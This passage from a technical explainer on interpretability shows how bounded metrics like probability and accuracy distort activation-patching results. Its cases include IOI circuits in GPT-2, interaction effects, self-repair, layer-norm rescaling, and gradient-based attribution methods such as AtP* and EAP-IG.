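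The scale of the plot is a likely reason that the log-probability flattens before the probability, even though both have slopes close to zero near $p = 1$. A rise in probability from 0.4 to 0.9 covers half the height of a probability axis. On a log-probability axis the same rise is only 0.8, which is easy to overlook if the curve has already climbed by many units. A plateau identified by eye therefore depends on the axis range as well as the metric.

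Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the results disagree. They expect the choice of metric to matter less when a researcher is confirming a circuit than when exploring. To confirm a circuit, the researcher patches many components at once and checks whether the model still does the task. If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be large enough to show on any reasonable metric. Accuracy can be a good choice here because the researcher often wants to know whether the model gets the answer right.

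Wiegreffe and colleagues scored patches in both logits and probabilities on the more recent models Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, rearranging the options so that the right letter changed, for example from A to B. They then copied the residual stream at the final token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned Olmo model, patches at layer 24 and later switched the predicted letter, but patches at earlier layers did not.

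A switch like this changes the top answer, so it appears on every metric. The choice of metric matters more for smaller effects. After layer 24, for example, the model slightly lowers the logits of the letters other than its top answer. Their probabilities are already close to zero, so a plot of probabilities would barely show the change.

Wiegreffe and colleagues still kept the probabilities, for reasons unrelated to saturation. Logit scales often differ between models, which makes raw logits hard to compare. The logits of the whole vocabulary can also rise by the same amount, which raises the logit of "A" without changing its probability.

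### Directions that rarely flip an answer

Makelov and colleagues could easily have missed their main finding if they had counted only flipped answers. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space by gradient descent. They trained the direction so that patching along it would make GPT-2 small answer an IOI prompt as if the two names in the first clause had been swapped. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer, which carries information about the names' positions.

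The search found a direction in both the MLP and the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues needed a way to tell whether the model normally uses each one. The MLP multiplies its 3,072 hidden activations by a matrix to produce 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on later parts of the model. They split the MLP direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a connected part, then patched along each separately. They split the residual-stream direction similarly, defining the connected part by what the three name movers can read.

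The table sets these results beside the three given earlier, in order of the average fall in the logit difference.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction, connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
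| 100 dimensions of the MLP | 62% | 13% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| 100 dimensions of the residual stream | 190% | 89% |

The patches rank in the same order on both scores, apart from a tie at 0%. But accuracy compresses the differences at the bottom of the table, which are the evidence for the paper's argument. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction cuts its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, while the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP, which includes everything that differs between the two prompts, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name.

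Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction combines two parts that the model does not normally connect. The disconnected part differs strongly between prompts but cannot affect the output, while the connected part can affect the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along the combined direction makes the connected part vary with the disconnected one. When measured by flipped answers, the same comparison gives 4.2%, 0.2% and 0.0%, and many researchers would have dismissed the direction as unimportant before asking how it worked.

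The illusion itself does not depend on the metric. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL to change the model's answer to a factual prompt, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome". The patches often changed the answer, and they stopped working without the disconnected part. Counting changed answers was enough to reveal the effect because the full patches were strong enough to flip answers.

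The IOI circuit illustrates why Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference for single components. Four heads write the information about the names' positions and mainly three others read it, so patching one of the three will probably not change the model's answer. They consider patching the residual stream more powerful because it affects all the information earlier layers have gathered at the patched token.

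Makelov and colleagues write that an average fall above 100% means the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. But a different direction they tested in the residual stream had an average fall of 111.5% and flipped only 45.1% of answers. Part of the gap may arise because a patch can put "John" above "Mary" while some third word stays on top, which does not count as a flip. On their test prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one about 99% of the time, but above every other token only about 91% of the time.

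The average percentage fall can also exceed 100% when most prompts are below that level, because the metric divides each prompt's fall by its own starting logit difference. If a patch lowers the logit difference by 2 on every prompt, the fall is 400% where the starting value was 0.5 and 40% where it was 5. A few prompts with small starting values can therefore raise the average above 100%.

### A ceiling that comes from the search

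Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on IOI in untrained language models with random weights. Their work concerns causal abstraction, in which researchers test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The IOI algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "A and B [...] A" or "A and B [...] B". The algorithm then outputs the name that appears only once.

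To test for such a variable, a researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the model's activations into new coordinates. The researcher assigns some coordinates to the variable and replaces them with their values from another prompt. The researcher then converts the result back into activations and checks whether the model's answer matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activation space. Sutter and colleagues also allowed non-linear maps, using small invertible neural networks.

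They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions. The main ones are that each layer's activations still identify the input, that every output can be reached from some activation at each layer, and that the network solves the task. Intuitively, if the activations identify both prompts, a complex enough map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and produce an activation that leads to it, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

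The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn IOI. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, untrained models of every size reached 100%. The smaller models scored lower after training than before it, possibly because their activations become harder for the map to use late in training.

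The largest model started to learn IOI around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, its interchange accuracy was almost perfect throughout training, so the score did not show when the model learned the task. With a linear map, interchange accuracy rose at roughly the same time as the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The ceiling also hid a difference between layers. In a small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps gave much lower accuracy at the third layer than at earlier ones. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to its maximum at every layer. For an algorithm that stores the whole first input, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, and further tests suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

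When a researcher trains a map until the answers match, a perfect score may reflect the power of the map rather than the structure of the model. Switching from accuracy to the logit difference is unlikely to help, because the training minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the required answer, and so favours maps that raise that answer's logit above the others. The logit difference would help with a different ceiling, in which two fixed patches both flip 99% of answers but by different margins, because it recovers the margins that accuracy discards.

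An experiment by Makelov and colleagues supports this with only a single linear direction. They created an MLP with random weights, matched the size of its outputs to that of the layer 8 MLP, and trained a direction in its activations. They then added the change caused by patching along this direction to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference on IOI by more than the direction from the real MLP had, so a random component looked important even though the metric was unbounded.

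Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is more informative, because a map that scores equally well on both is no evidence of what the model learned. Testing on new data also helps, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that a perfect map can be learned from limited examples or that it will work on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates left out of the training data. They found that the search for directions can overfit when the training prompts contain only a few names.

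## Can saturation make independent components look redundant or cooperative?

A bounded score can make independent components look redundant or cooperative. Researchers often test for independence by patching two components separately and then together. If the components are independent, the joint effect should equal the sum of the separate effects. In denoising, a smaller joint effect suggests that the components are redundant, because either one can restore much of what the other restores. A larger joint effect suggests that they cooperate, because each depends on the other.

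Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two patches each add 3 to the logit difference $d$ whether or not the other is present.

| Baseline | Gain in $p$ from one patch | Sum of the two gains | Gain in $p$ from both | The patches look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | 0.453 | 0.905 | 0.498 | redundant |
| $d = -3$ | 0.453 | 0.905 | 0.905 | independent |
| $d = -6$ | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.498 | cooperative |

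Both patches together add 6 to $d$ in every row, the sum of their separate effects. From $d = 0$, one patch produces most of the possible increase in probability and leaves little for the other. From $d = -6$, one patch moves the model off the flat part of the sigmoid, so the other acts where the curve is steep. The result at $d = -3$ is correct only by coincidence, because the steps from −3 to 0 and from 0 to 3 raise the probability equally.

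Two patches that independently raise $d$ look redundant in probability if the midpoint between the unpatched $d$ and the jointly patched $d$ is above zero, and cooperative if it is below zero. In log-probability they can only look redundant, because the slope of log-probability never increases as $d$ rises.

The problem is worse when the metric is accuracy. If $d$ starts at $-4$, neither patch alone corrects the answer but both together do, so each seems useless without the other. If $d$ starts at $-2$, either patch alone corrects the answer, and adding the other doesn't improve accuracy.

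### Interactions that depend on the scale

Statisticians call a departure from additivity an interaction. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978) that many interactions disappear when a researcher changes the measurement scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues found in *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions* (2012) that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of this problem.

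An interaction is removable if some rescaling makes the effects additive while keeping the scores in the same order. The apparent redundancy and cooperation in the two-patch example are both removable, since converting $p$ to log-odds removes them.

Order-preserving rescaling cannot remove a crossover interaction. Suppose patch A raises the score when patch B is absent and lowers it when B is present. The rescaling preserves both directions, but if the effects were additive, A would move the score in the same direction in both cases. The researcher also has to check whether B's effect changes direction depending on A, because a crossover may appear only in B's effect. If neither patch's effect changes direction and no scores are tied, some order-preserving rescaling will make the four scores additive.

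If patching A alone, B alone or both together produces the same $d$, no rescaling of $d$ can make the second patch add anything. But equal accuracy is only weak evidence that $d$ is the same in all three cases.

Even a crossover is reliable evidence of an interaction only on a single prompt. Suppose A adds 2 to $d$ on one prompt and subtracts 2 on another, while B adds 6 on both. The first prompt starts at $d = 0$ and the second at $d = -6$. Without B, patch A raises the mean probability by 0.19, almost entirely because of the first prompt. With B, the prompts start at $d = 6$ and $d = 0$, and A lowers the mean probability by 0.19. A's average effect changes sign even though the two patches are additive in logits on both prompts.

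If four scores have no crossover, a researcher cannot tell from them alone whether two components interact. The researcher also needs a reason to prefer one scale, and for language models the additive residual stream is a reason to prefer logits.

### AND and OR circuits

Components can also be truly redundant or cooperative. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which component C reads from A and B, and only C connects to the output. In an AND circuit, C needs both inputs. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks it. In an OR circuit, either input is enough. Denoising A alone restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does not break it because B is still clean.

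A researcher who only denoises will therefore miss A and B in an AND circuit, and one who only noises will miss them in an OR circuit. AND circuits can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR circuits when a model has backup heads.

On a probability scale, an additive pair can look like either circuit, even if we run both experiments. The table shows the effect of patching one component as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. In the additive pairs, each component contributes 3 to $d$.

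| Components | Denoise one, share of $p$ | Noise one, share of $p$ | Either, share of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect OR | 100% | 0% | 100% denoising, 0% noising |
| Additive, corrupted $d = 0$, clean $d = 6$ | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| Perfect AND | 0% | 100% | 0% denoising, 100% noising |
| Additive, corrupted $d = -6$, clean $d = 0$ | 9% | 91% | 50% |

The direction of patching also changes how to read a joint effect. An effect larger than the sum of the individual effects suggests redundancy when a researcher removes components and cooperation when a researcher restores them. Removal suggests redundancy because each component could compensate when only the other was removed.

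The IOI circuit contains redundancy that is visible in logits, so the sigmoid cannot explain it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing GPT-2 small's three name movers changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads largely make up for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

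### Self-repair

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zeros, its average, or its output on an unrelated prompt. Self-repair occurs when later components partly make up for the loss. A small drop in probability after ablation could come from self-repair or from the probability starting near its ceiling.

Two measurements in logits separate these explanations:

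- **The total effect** is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates a component and lets all later components respond.
- **The direct effect** is the change when the researcher ablates the component but holds all the others at their original values.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as an ablation's total effect minus its direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

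Suppose two heads on different prompts each contribute 3 directly to $d$. Ablating the first lowers $d$ from 5.7 to 2.7. Ablating the second lowers it only from 3 to 2.1, because later components restore 70% of the loss. The probability falls by about 6 percentage points in both cases, but the total effects on $d$ are −3 and −0.9, so only the second prompt shows self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole layers and measured the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. In some examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after they ablated an earlier one, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

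At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. By that depth, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair.

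Self-repair varies too much for the 70% figure to serve as a general correction factor. When Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text, self-repair differed greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

#### Does layer norm create a false interaction?

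Logits are not perfectly additive either, because the final layer norm divides the residual stream by a scale factor $S$ that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. With no other response from the model, the change in the right answer's logit $z$ is

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

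where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, as if later components had repaired more than half the damage.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They suggest freezing the scale factor during ablation, or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most. Rescaling usually affects a logit difference less than a single logit. If $d$ is 3, the same 2% rescaling adds only 0.06 to it.

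#### Backups and counterweights

A total effect can be smaller than the direct effect even when the model has no backup for the ablated component. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By their definition, this is $0.7x$ of self-repair. The two components interact, but they aren't redundant, because no component takes over the early one's work.

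Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed those neurons' activations from their normal values to the values they take on a matched statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much individual later components contributed to the difference between the true and false logits.

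Of 81 later components, 68 had contributions that changed reliably with the size of the intervention. For 52 of these, the contribution moved against the signal from the main neurons. These "counterweights" already opposed the signal in the normal run, and their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three intervention strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If the components had been dormant backups that switched on after a failure, their contributions should have stayed flat and then risen.

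The responses levelled off beyond the opposite statement's values. Ahmad and colleagues measured in logits, so this plateau came from the model rather than the metric. They chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, and a few points within the normal range can't rule out every other smooth curve. Their evidence supports counterweights as a common mechanism but does not show that every case of self-repair works this way.

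Some heads seem to behave more like backups. Gong and colleagues ranked each head in GPT-2 small by how much its ablation effect grew after they removed the name movers. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed the name movers and froze the highly ranked heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, so the heads' response to the removal had been preserving the answer.

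Their ranking score weights logit changes by the original output probabilities. In a two-way choice it reduces to $p(1-p)(\Delta d)^2$, so prompts near the ceiling or floor contribute little to the score. But the weights are the same before and after the removal, so they cannot cause the growth. An unweighted version still ranked the backups correctly 90.5% of the time.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of response by cutting connections. Completely ablating "retrieval heads" made selected backup heads contribute more. Removing the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of chosen later heads had no such effect on the backups, but it made heads that suppress copying contribute more. The suppressing heads apparently respond to the missing input itself, while the backups respond to wider changes in the computation, so self-repair probably has more than one explanation.

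### Patching several layers at once

The same question arises when researchers patch a window of adjacent layers, as Meng and colleagues did to locate factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of patching a window of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the layers' separate effects. They corrupted the prompts with noise, patched the last subject token and scored the results by probability.

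| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Patching a whole window may stop corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone. But the metric could produce ratios of this size without any interaction. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, and patching each of five layers independently adds 0.31 to the answer's log-odds. Patching one layer raises the probability by 0.017, so the five separate effects sum to 0.085. Patching all five together raises it by 0.149, which is 1.75 times that sum.

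The metric probably does not explain the whole gap. Zhang and Nanda found that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum across the window sizes, metrics and corruption methods they tried. If this also holds for the logit difference, some of the excess comes from the model. But measuring in probability could inflate that excess considerably. In the same example, if each layer adds 0.16 alone but the five together add 20% more than their sum, the ratio measured by probability is about 1.73, almost the same as with five independent layers that each add 0.31.

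Summing the separate effects can also cause an error in the other direction. If one layer helps partly by improving the output of the next, the sum counts that shared benefit twice, which makes the ratio smaller.

In many newer models, the next layer may instead undo part of a single-layer patch. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions during normal runs in five of seven model families. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. Patching a window of layers would prevent such reversals inside it by fixing the later layers' outputs. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so these reversals probably don't explain Zhang and Nanda's result.

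A cleaner test is to measure direct effects by patching the layers separately and together while holding all other components and the layer-norm scale at their corrupted values. These effects on the logit difference must add up exactly. Any excess that appears in the logit difference only once the other components can change comes from the model's computation or from layer norm. Any further excess that appears only in probability comes from the metric.

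## Why do fast gradient estimates miss important components?

Each patch described so far needs its own run of the model, so testing many components takes a lot of compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges, or connections from one component's output to another's input, in GPT-2 small. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

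Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects at once. It treats the metric $m$ as a linear function of each activation $a$, so the estimated effect of a patch is the change in the activation times the metric's slope:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

The researcher runs the model once on each of the two prompts to get the activations. One backward pass through the clean run then gives the slope of the metric with respect to every activation, so three passes are enough to estimate every component's effect.

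Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to rank the components, then patch the top ones. Patching exposes any component that the estimate overrated, but researchers never patch a component that the estimate put near zero, so missing an important component is the more serious error.

### A flat metric

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the clean run has a logit difference of $d = 6$, so the preferred answer has probability $p = 0.9975$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $d$ is then $p(1-p) = 0.0025$. If a patch lowers $d$ by 8, attribution patching estimates that $p$ falls by $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$. The patch actually lowers $d$ to −2 and $p$ to 0.12, a loss of 0.88. For log-probability, the estimated loss is also 0.02, while the actual loss is 2.12. If the metric is $d$ itself, the estimated loss is 8, which is exact when $d$ responds linearly to the activation.

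The size of the error depends on where the patch starts.

| Change in $d$ | Slope of $p$ at the start | Estimated change in $p$ | Real change in $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | 0.0025 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.105 | +0.84 | +0.88 |
| 0 to −8 | 0.25 | −2.00 | −0.50 |

The gradient estimate happens to be nearly right when denoising from $d = -2$. Starting from $d = 0$, it gives a fall of 2 in the probability, which can fall by at most 0.5.

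When a researcher averages over prompts, a flat metric can change the ranking of the estimates, just as it can change the ranking of real effects. A prompt at $d = 0$ then counts about 100 times as much as a prompt at $d = 6$, so the average can miss a component that matters only on confidently answered prompts. Kramár and colleagues used log-probability for their main results and found some evidence that other metrics gave similar rankings, though they checked this only on IOI prompts.

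KL divergence from the clean run fails completely as a metric because it reaches its minimum in the clean run. Its gradient there is zero, so every component gets an estimate of exactly 0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applied the method to edges, used task-specific metrics to avoid this.

### A flat attention weight

Gradient estimates can miss important components even when the metric is unbounded, because the model contains softmaxes of its own. An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it can read from. The dot product of the query with a key gives that token a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid of its score, so the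 numbers from the last example apply again.

Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.9975, and moving all of this weight elsewhere would lower the logit difference $d$ by about 3. Patching the key at "Mary" lowers its attention score by 8, which reduces the weight to 0.12. As a result, $d$ falls by 2.6, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.06. A researcher relying on this estimate would miss the key, even with the logit difference as the metric.

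Saturated attention also changes how components rank on a single prompt, because it shrinks the estimates only for components whose effects pass through it. Kramár and colleagues compared real and estimated ranks in Pythia-12B on a pair of prompts about countries and their cities. Many keys and queries had estimated ranks that were far too low, and patching many of these substantially changed the attention weights.

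MLP neurons also have a flat region, where their input is well below zero. Kramár and colleagues mostly avoided it by patching each neuron's output instead of its input. This doesn't change the result of a real patch, but it makes the linear estimate more accurate.

### The corrections in AtP\*

AtP\* adds two corrections to attribution patching. One recomputes the attention softmax exactly and applies the linear approximation only to what comes after it.

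1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys and apply softmax. This gives the attention weights that each head would have after the patch.
4. Multiply the change in the weights by the slope of the metric with respect to the weights.

The same idea applied to the key in the example gives the correct change in weight, −0.88, and an estimated fall in $d$ of 2.6. Keys take more computation because each one affects the attention from every later token. Recomputing the attention weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to one another, and Kramár and colleagues use this to make the time proportional to the square of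 the length. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other correction, GradDrop, deals with effects that cancel. A component may raise the metric directly and lower it through a later layer, as happens in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 3 and the effect through layer 8 is −2.5, so the total is 0.5. If the linear approximation gives −3 for the effect through layer 8, an error of only 20%, the estimated total is 0.

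GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate without layer $\ell$, the component's score on one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell|.$$

In a 12-layer model, the estimate in the example is 3 without layer 8 and 0 without any other layer. The score is therefore 3/11, or 0.27, which is still too low but no longer zero. Kramár and colleagues highlighted three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks GradDrop greatly improved. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation occurred. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

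Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest real effects and confirm those effects by patching. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* did even better. For attention components in Pythia-12B on the country prompts, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction.

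GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. It also needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, the softmax correction alone for attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts. Their recommendations are for noising. AtP\* did notably worse on IOI with denoising, and they could not explain why.

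AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a check. They patch random subsets of the components that ranked too low to verify, and compare the average effects of subsets with and without a given component. From this comparison they calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect that the ranking missed.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Another solution is to measure the slope at several points between the two runs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method, integrated gradients, to find which parts of an input matter to a network's output. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a network $F$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

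$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. Attributions calculated this way always add up, across all features, to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

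Hanna and colleagues combined this with attribution patching for edges and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. They multiply that average by the full change in the activation. Five blends were enough in their tests, so the method takes about five times as long as the plain version. If $d$ moved evenly from −2 to 6 along the path, five steps would give an estimate of 0.78 for a loss of 0.88, compared with 0.02 from the plain gradient. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because its slope is zero on the clean prompt but not once the input differs from it.

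Integrated gradients blend the two prompts, which moves every component at once, while a patch moves only one. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the entire path. Yet setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Two components in an AND circuit could behave the same way, and integrated gradients would then miss one that noising would find.

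#### Gains on GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits from the highest-scoring edges and replaced the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones. They then measured how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

- In subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), plain attribution patching found circuits that preserved none of the performance until they contained 1,000 edges. It had given too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task needs.
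- In naming the country of a capital city, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher at every size.
- On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG found better circuits, but its estimates were not more accurate by every measure. Its scores correlated better with the real patching effects, at above 0.8 on every task. However, their total error was not consistently smaller, and their ranking of all edges was further from the real one. EAP-IG's advantage was mainly in the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

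*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that a straight path can still spend steps where the gradient is almost zero. For an edge in the IOI circuit, this happened in the first and last fifths of the path. These regions wouldn't distort an exact integral, since the output changes little there, but they matter when there are only five steps. EAP-GP instead chooses each step by gradient descent, moving in the direction that brings the model's output closest to that of the corrupted run. The paper reports circuits up to 17.7% more faithful on individual datasets, using GPT-2 models. The score still multiplies the average gradient by the full change in the activation, so a path that stays mostly where the gradient is large could overestimate the effect.

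*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing a model's knowledge, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), on why models overstate their confidence, both use EAP-IG because of saturation. Both describe saturation as a neuron's gradient vanishing when the neuron is fully active. That description fits an attention weight near 1 better than a neuron in GPT-2, whose gradient vanishes when it is inactive.

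#### Results on newer models

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on newer models, using the logit difference as the metric. They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measured how far each circuit's normalised logit difference was from the full model's. The table shows the area between the circuits' curve and the full model's across those sizes, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.7. One integrated version blends the input embeddings, and the other blends the activations of one layer at a time. Blending activations multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

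| Task and model | Plain gradient | Blended inputs | Blended activations | Real patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | not run |
| Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | not run |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | not run |

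Blending inputs gave the best results on average, but the plain gradient did better on both Llama tasks in the table. A flat metric cannot explain the large improvement for Qwen on IOI, because the metric was the logit difference. Saturation inside the model is a plausible cause, although averaging the gradient also corrects for other kinds of curvature.

Real patching did surprisingly badly in Qwen, even though the gradient methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples, which may have made its scores noisier. It also tests each edge alone, so it can underrate redundant edges. The gradient methods share this weakness, and estimating each edge's separate effect more accurately would not remove it.

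Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges directly. The plain gradient ranked a true edge above a false one 73% of the time, compared with 71% for blended inputs and 81% for blended activations. In the later shared task on the same benchmark, Arad and colleagues found that two other strategies, combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions, worked particularly well.

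## Does the logit difference solve the problem?

The logit difference $d$ has so far been the main remedy for compressed scores. Zhang and Nanda used it to find the negative head they had missed when using probability, and it can distinguish self-repair from a ceiling effect. But $d$ also has a limit, and it can mislead in ways that probability does not.

### Why contributions add up in logits

The argument for $d$ starts from the residual stream, which is a sum of component outputs. After the last layer, the stream is exactly $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ and the embedding counts as a component.

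The model then reads the logits off this sum almost linearly. The final normalisation divides $h$ by a scale factor $S$, and the unembedding takes the dot product of the result with one vector per token. Let $u$ be the correct answer's vector minus the wrong answer's. Apart from a constant,

$$d = \frac{u \cdot h}{S} = \sum_i \frac{u \cdot c_i}{S}.$$

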